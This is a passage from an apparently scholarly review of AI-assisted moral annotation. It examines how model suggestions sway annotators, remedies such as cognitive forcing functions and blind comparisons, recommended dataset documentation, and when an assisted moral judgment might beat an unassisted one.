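Chintalapati and colleagues acknowledge that counting edits can't rule out an influence on the answers. In the simple model, replacing 42.4% of the answers means only that a is at most 0.576. The manual assessments don't show whether there was an influence either, because they cover different reports and five experts worked on them, while two worked on the assisted set.

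The researchers did limit the consequences by storing the model's original answers alongside the experts' final ones and using only the manual assessments to score models. A moral dataset could adopt both practices with little extra work. Storing the original answers would also let later researchers compare the results of a blind audit with the model's suggestions.

### Making people think before they accept

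Measuring the influence of suggestions doesn't reduce it. One family of remedies, called cognitive forcing functions, interrupts people before they can accept a recommendation. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 online participants:

- Participants decided first and could update their answer after seeing the suggestion.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
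- They waited 30 seconds for it to appear.

Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, participants who immediately saw its suggestion and explanation followed the suggestion 64% of the time. With the forcing functions, this fell to 48%.

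The share who found the right ingredient on those questions rose from 8% to 27%, compared with 49% among people without AI help. The forcing functions recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. None of the three worked significantly better than the others.

Across all questions, participants found the right ingredient about as often with forcing functions (57%) as without them (56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that accuracy on questions with correct suggestions fell from about 72% to 67%. The forcing functions apparently made people less likely to follow any suggestion, right or wrong, which resembles what Fogliato and colleagues found with radiologists.

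When the goal is to record unaided opinion, getting annotators to follow fewer suggestions is an improvement in itself. But of the three forcing functions, only having annotators decide first guarantees a blind label. An annotator who has to wait 30 seconds may or may not use the time to form her own view.

None of Buçinca and colleagues' designs asked people for a reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier work as showing that people rely less on AI when they must consider why a suggestion might be wrong. That earlier work appears to be Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, so the citation is not separate evidence that asking for reasons works.

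Asking annotators for reasons could even increase the suggestion's influence. If the suggestion causes selective recall, an annotator's reasons will favour the suggested label, and writing them down may make her more certain of it. Asking for her reasons before the suggestion appears avoids this and also gives the project a record of her own reasoning.

Forcing functions also have a practical drawback. Participants found the system more complex with them, and when a suggestion was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. Paid annotators have to use whatever form they receive, but they may leave a project they find tedious.

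### Alternatives and confidence

Another idea is to show several possible labels so that no single one becomes the default, but the order of the list then becomes a suggestion. *When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) studies a mathematical model in which an algorithm ranks options and a person picks from the top few. If the person treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth, the two together are always less accurate than the algorithm alone, however many options the person sees. If the ranking anchors the person's judgement, showing fewer options, or only one, can be best.

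That analysis is about accuracy, so it doesn't show that a single suggestion preserves independent judgment. It does suggest that a moral annotation form should list alternatives in random order and without scores. The alternatives can also share a mistake. In the meal experiment, when the software misidentified the ingredient to remove, all four of its suggested replacements were for the wrong ingredient. Similarly, a list of three moral foundations for a tweet won't help if the tweet has no moral content and the list has no "none" option.

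A form could also drop the recommendation and give the best case for each answer. For the salesperson story, it might say that the visitor never got to speak and that the householder owed him no conversation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) explores a related framework, evaluative AI, which moves away from choosing between showing a recommendation first and asking the person first. In the trolley experiments, a bare recommendation was about as influential as one with reasons, or more so, so dropping the recommendation might remove most of the influence. But the choice and wording of the reasons could still favour one side.

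Little evidence suggests that showing the model's confidence reduces the influence of its suggestions. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants a confidence percentage whenever the system was uncertain, but their results did not differ significantly from those of participants who saw only an explanation. The radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' study saw confidence scores for every finding and still relied on some wrong answers.

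*Who Should I Trust* (2023) tests more active uses of confidence. Software estimates whether the person or the AI system is more likely to be right on each case. When the person is more likely to be right, she decides before seeing the recommendation in one version and never sees it in another.

A contested moral item may have no right answer from which to estimate either probability. A project could instead hide suggestions on items where people disagree in a small blind pilot, and keep them on clear-cut items.

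### Effort and the choice of reviewers

Accepting a suggested label should take as much work as correcting it. In the *Bias in the Loop* experiment with emissions tables, people rejected fewer suggestions when each rejection required a correction. A form could ask all annotators to choose from the same list, with no option ticked in advance, whether or not they agree with the model.

Requiring the same effort to accept or reject a suggestion can remove only the influence that comes from saving work. In the trolley experiments, rejecting the advice took no extra work, yet many people followed it.

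Choosing sceptical reviewers is a riskier remedy. Sceptics reject more correct labels, and their moral views may differ from other people's, so a dataset reviewed only by sceptics may not represent the population whose opinions it is supposed to record.

Recruiting people who enjoy thinking is not enough either. Buçinca and colleagues divided their participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. With plain explanations, the high scorers followed wrong suggestions about the ingredient 77% of the time and the low scorers 50%. The low scorers were hardly more accurate, because they made more mistakes of their own. Forcing functions reduced the high scorers' rate to 57%. The low scorers' rate fell to 37%, but that drop was not statistically significant.

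*From Evidence to Decision* reviews studies in which experts who decided before seeing AI advice were less likely to use it, even when the AI system was more accurate. This would help keep their labels independent, but they would also use fewer good suggestions.

### What the documentation should state

Readers can judge the phrase "human-verified" only if they know what people saw and how their answers compare with blind ones. A dataset's documentation should therefore state:

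- **The model's part:** which model and prompt produced the suggestions, and whether a model also wrote the stories, chose the items or helped with the guidelines.
- **The screen:** what annotators saw before answering, including any rationale, confidence score or pre-ticked box, and what they had to do to reject a label.
- **The coverage:** how many items people reviewed, how many people reviewed each one, and how the project chose them.
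- **The individual labels:** every answer before discussion or filtering, marked as blind or assisted, together with the model's original proposal.
- **The blind comparison:** the acceptance rate and the blind match rate on the same items, with intervals, the number of annotators and the method of assigning them.
- **Agreement:** separate figures for blind and assisted labels, calculated before any discussion, and the number of items removed because people disagreed.
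- **The annotators:** how the project recruited them, whether they had seen the model's suggestions on other items, and whether they were allowed to use AI tools.
- **Model scores:** which models the project tested against labels that they or related models had suggested.

The blind comparison is the most informative entry. Suppose annotators accepted 90% of suggestions, and labels from a blind arm matched 85% of those suggestions on the same items. Then a is about 0.33 (0.05/0.15), so annotators adopted about a third of the suggestions they would otherwise have disagreed with, which changed about five labels in 100 overall. If the blind match rate on contested items were 55%, the same value of a would mean that suggestions changed 15 labels in 100 on those items. The documentation should therefore give these figures separately for clear-cut and contested items.

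## When an assisted moral judgment may be better than an unassisted one

The previous section described how far suggestions move people away from their blind labels, but that movement doesn't show that the blind labels were better. A person who has seen a suggestion, especially one with a rationale, may sometimes judge better than she would have alone.

Blind annotators miss things. By her two-hundredth story, an annotator may skim and overlook that the householder closed the door before the salesperson could speak. She may also misread the codebook, the written instructions that define the labels. Models can catch such omissions, as one did for the speaker attributes in *WhoSaidIt*.

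People also sometimes answer the same moral question differently when asked again. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people rate six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then rate them again about a week later. On average, 14% of ratings moved from one side of the scale to the other. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On pairs that divided opinion, participants changed their answers 10% to 18% of the time.

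A rationale can correct a slip, but it can also raise a consideration the annotator missed. For example, it might point out that the householder could have refused just as firmly after letting the visitor say hello. If an annotator who had answered "not wrong" would have thought of this and changed her answer on her own, given an hour, then her assisted label is closer to her settled view than her blind one.

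The instability of annotators' answers is a weaker argument for assistance. If everyone had a settled view and occasionally answered against it, a 14% reversal rate would mean that about 8% of answers were slips (2 × 0.076 × 0.924 = 0.14). A majority vote among annotators cancels out most slips, but it doesn't remove the effect of a suggestion they all saw.

### Considered judgments

Philosophers don't usually treat every gut reaction as evidence either. John Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, looked for principles that would account for people's "considered" moral judgments, which had to meet seven conditions:

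- The judge won't suffer for deciding one way or the other.
- She doesn't stand to gain from the decision.
- The case is a real conflict of interests, preferably an everyday one.
- She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
- She feels certain.
- Competent people reach the same judgment on similar cases at other times.
- She didn't reach the judgment by consciously applying ethical principles.

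Rawls later simplified this list in *A Theory of Justice* to the ability, the opportunity and the desire to make the right decision, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*.

Few annotation labels would meet Rawls's 1951 conditions for a considered judgment. A crowdworker who spends a minute on a stranger's story has heard only one side. A good rationale from the model could bring her closer to a considered judgment by presenting the other side. But a suggestion could also take her further from one if she fears that the project will reject work that disagrees with the model. Rawls does not require people to judge alone, and he expects a competent judge to reconsider when others give her reasons.

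Rawls excluded judgments that apply ethical principles because nobody can fairly test a principle against judgments that people reached by using it. For the same reason, researchers can't fairly test a model against labels it suggested, however thoughtful the reviewers are.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, argue that it is better to admit judgments that may be distorted, and examine them along with everything else, than to exclude them from the start. On that view, an assisted judgment is admissible, but someone still has to examine it, which is difficult if the dataset stores only one click per item.

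### Descriptive and prescriptive annotation

Whether assistance improves a label depends on what the label is for. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish two aims. In descriptive annotation, people give their own beliefs, so the dataset works like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief set out in the project's guidelines. A project that doesn't choose between these aims ends up with data that serve neither well.

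In one experiment, three randomly assigned groups of 20 annotators labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not. Agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.20 in the group asked for their personal feelings and 0.78 in the group given detailed guidelines. It was 0.15 in a control group that was asked whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech but was given only a short definition. The detailed guidelines therefore seem to have produced the higher agreement, since asking about criteria instead of feelings made little difference without them.

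Moral labels have a third use, as evidence of what is actually right. Anyone who marks a model's verdict "correct" because it matches the dataset uses labels this way, unless they mean only that it matches public opinion or a rulebook.

### Recording what a population thinks

Suppose a project wants to estimate the share of adults who would call the householder's action wrong, and the true figure is 40%. Its annotators read the rationale about letting the visitor say hello, and 58% of them answer "wrong". Their answers may be better thought out than the public's, but 58% still overestimates the public's figure, because the public hasn't read the rationale. A project could study what people would think after hearing arguments, but it would need to present both sides and describe the result as informed opinion.

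Annotators' independence from the suggestion matters most when the labels are meant to capture the majority view. For this use, the case for assistance is strongest with small panels. Suppose 60% of people hold the majority view of an item, and annotators adopt suggestions with probability a = 0.3. A panel of five that sees no suggestion finds the majority view 68% of the time. This rises to 86% if the panel sees a suggestion that matches the majority view and falls to 35% if the suggestion doesn't match. Suggestions would therefore improve the panel's labels if the model predicted the majority view on more than about 65% of such items. With 101 annotators, the model would have to predict it on about 98% of them.

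Models match people least on contested items. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole with 51,776 verdicts from readers, and had ten models judge each dilemma as many times as readers had. The models' verdicts were close to the readers' when nearly all readers agreed. When readers were almost evenly split, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from GPT models differed from the readers' share by about 34 percentage points on average. Even the best models often gave one verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable".

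### Asking a model what a group thinks

Russo and colleagues asked the models for their own verdicts. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) instead asked both models and people to estimate what percentage of a group, such as women, would find an online comment toxic. They then compared both sets of estimates with at least 50 group members' own ratings of the comment.

A single estimate from a GPT model was more accurate than a single person's estimate for women, men and non-binary people alike. For women, it was about as accurate as averaging three to five women's own ratings. Amin and colleagues explain this by splitting up the error of an average of k estimates:

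expected squared error = bias² + cV + (1 − c)V/k

Here V is the variance of individual estimates, and c is the correlation between their errors. If a share f of the group finds a comment toxic, the yes/no ratings of randomly chosen members are unbiased and uncorrelated, but their variance, V = f(1 − f), is large. A model's answers hardly vary, so most of its error is bias.

Matching three to five people is a modest achievement, because so small a sample gives only a rough estimate. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, the share in a random sample of four women is typically off by about 24 percentage points (√(0.6 × 0.4/4)). With 50 women, the typical error is 7 points. Sampling more women keeps reducing the error, but running the same model again does little to reduce it.

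The models were also less reliable for some groups than for others. On a second dataset, about the safety of chatbot conversations, one model's error grew as groups became more specific and was generally larger for less common groups. People were better than most of the models at predicting how men's and non-binary people's reactions to a comment would differ. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse, apparently because the model began to apply a standard of toxicity (a prescriptive task, in Röttger and colleagues' terms) instead of predicting what people think (a descriptive one).

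Brown and colleagues used broad demographic categories, which could have hidden such errors. In their more reassuring results, the probability that a model's label matched an annotator's stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 across gender, race and education. Neither study covers moral verdicts, and Amin and colleagues warn against assuming that their result applies to such verdicts.

An accurate percentage would also show how divided a group is. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) gives the variance of a yes/no label as p(1 − p), where p is the proportion of annotators who answer yes. A model can predict the right amount of disagreement and still get the majority wrong, for example by predicting 80% when the answer is 20%. A percentage also doesn't show who disagrees or why.

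Even a good model estimate is more useful if annotators don't see it. If the estimate is as informative as four human labels, combining it with five blind labels would at best be as informative as nine labels, and only if the model's errors are unrelated to the annotators'. Annotators who have seen the estimate will partly repeat it, so combining it with their labels would count some of the model's error twice.

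### Applying a rulebook

Suppose a platform forbids calls to bar people from public places because of their religion, disability or age. A post demands that a pub turn away anyone over 70. An annotator forgets that the rule covers age and marks the post "allowed". She then sees the suggested label "violation: age", rereads the rule and corrects her answer. The project loses nothing by this, because her task was to apply the rule rather than give her personal opinion of the post.

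Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) offer evidence in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that models can apply written rules well. They independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same codebooks as 13 models and 165 crowdworkers. Recent models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other, while crowdworkers agreed with the researchers much less often. Clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement among the researchers and between them and the models.

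These tasks were about politics, not morality, and nobody saw a model's label before deciding. The researchers also drafted the codebooks with help from GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested. They checked the drafts against the published articles, but the wording may still have suited models better than people. The result supports using a model as a second reader of the rules, but it doesn't show that people apply the rules better after seeing the model's answer.

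Some independence is still useful in prescriptive annotation, because disagreement can expose gaps in the rules. If the platform's rule doesn't cover jokes, annotators working without suggestions will split over a joke about pensioners, and someone will notice the gap. If annotators see the suggestion "violation" and all accept it, that label in effect settles the question. A project can therefore test its rules on a sample annotated without suggestions before it shows anyone suggestions.

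A model can also help without showing its label. Nakamura and colleagues found that models disagreed with each other mainly on texts that also divided people, so they propose using these disagreements to choose texts for human review. In *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), annotators record which guideline supports each label. A second person could then check an accepted suggestion against that guideline.

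### Estimating what is right

In one of Boerstler and colleagues' pairs, Patient A would gain 25 years of life and Patient B 20. Patient B had waited two years longer and would be able to work 30 hours a week after the transplant, while Patient A could work 10. About 63% of answers favoured Patient A. Suppose a hospital wants the best answer it can get rather than a measure of popular opinion. Someone who had counted working hours without thinking might judge better after reading a rationale that they shouldn't count, because medical care is not a reward for productivity.

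For this use, independence has no value in itself. A suggestion is worth showing if it makes the right answer more likely, assuming there is one. Let r be the annotator's accuracy without help and q the model's accuracy. If she adopts right and wrong suggestions equally readily, then

assisted accuracy = aq + (1 − a)r

If an annotator sometimes adopts the model's label regardless of whether it is correct, her accuracy improves only if the model is right more often than she is. Nobody can measure the model's accuracy on contested moral questions, because nobody has an answer key for them.

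An annotator who can tell good suggestions from bad ones can become more accurate even when the suggestions are random. Suppose she is right 70% of the time on her own, and the suggestions are right half the time. If she adopts 35% of them regardless of quality, her accuracy falls to 63%. If she instead adopts suggestions that contradict her 60% of the time when they are right and 10% of the time when they are wrong, her accuracy rises to 75.5%.

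Someone who would follow advice for an action as readily as advice against it gains no insight from the advice, because her verdict depends on which advice she happened to receive. This was true of many of Krügel and colleagues' participants in the trolley experiments. A defender of assistance can reply that a real dilemma has good arguments on both sides, so a reasonable person who hears only one side might be persuaded by whichever it is. This supports showing both sides, as Rawls's conditions require, but it doesn't explain why a recommendation without any argument was about as influential as one with reasons.

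### Deliberation and deference

People also influence each other when they discuss moral questions, and few would say this spoils their judgment. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that philosophers needn't worry about people changing their minds if they do so for reasons. They cite studies in which people revised a moral belief after reading a strong counter-argument. It seems arbitrary to distrust an argument from a model if the same argument from a friend can improve a verdict.

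Friends and colleagues bring different arguments to different people, while a model may give thousands of annotators similar ones. Russo and colleagues used software to identify the values in the reasons that models and readers gave. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of the readers'. Autonomy alone made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the readers'. A model's rationales might therefore often mention the householder's right to decide who gets his time, and rarely mention concerns that matter to fewer people. Amin and colleagues similarly warn that a model with a stable bias can reinforce a monoculture of views.

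An annotator can also question a friend, whereas most annotation forms only let her accept or reject a rationale. But people don't always deliberate when they judge in company. In Bocian and colleagues' experiment, people often changed their verdicts after actors just stated the opposite. The value of a suggestion depends on how the annotator uses it, which a project can test.

If the annotator is deliberating, a relevant rationale should change her verdict more often than an irrelevant one attached to the same label. She should also be able to apply the reason to a new case. Suppose she accepts "wrong" for the salesperson story because the visitor never got to speak. When she later judges two new stories without suggestions, she should be more critical of someone who hangs up on a charity caller before the caller has spoken than of someone who hangs up after hearing the whole appeal.

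If the annotator accepted the reason, she should be more likely than annotators who never saw the label to condemn hanging up before the caller has spoken, but no more likely to condemn hanging up after the appeal. If she only became harsher in general, she should condemn both more often than they do. If she simply deferred to the label, she should judge both about as they do.
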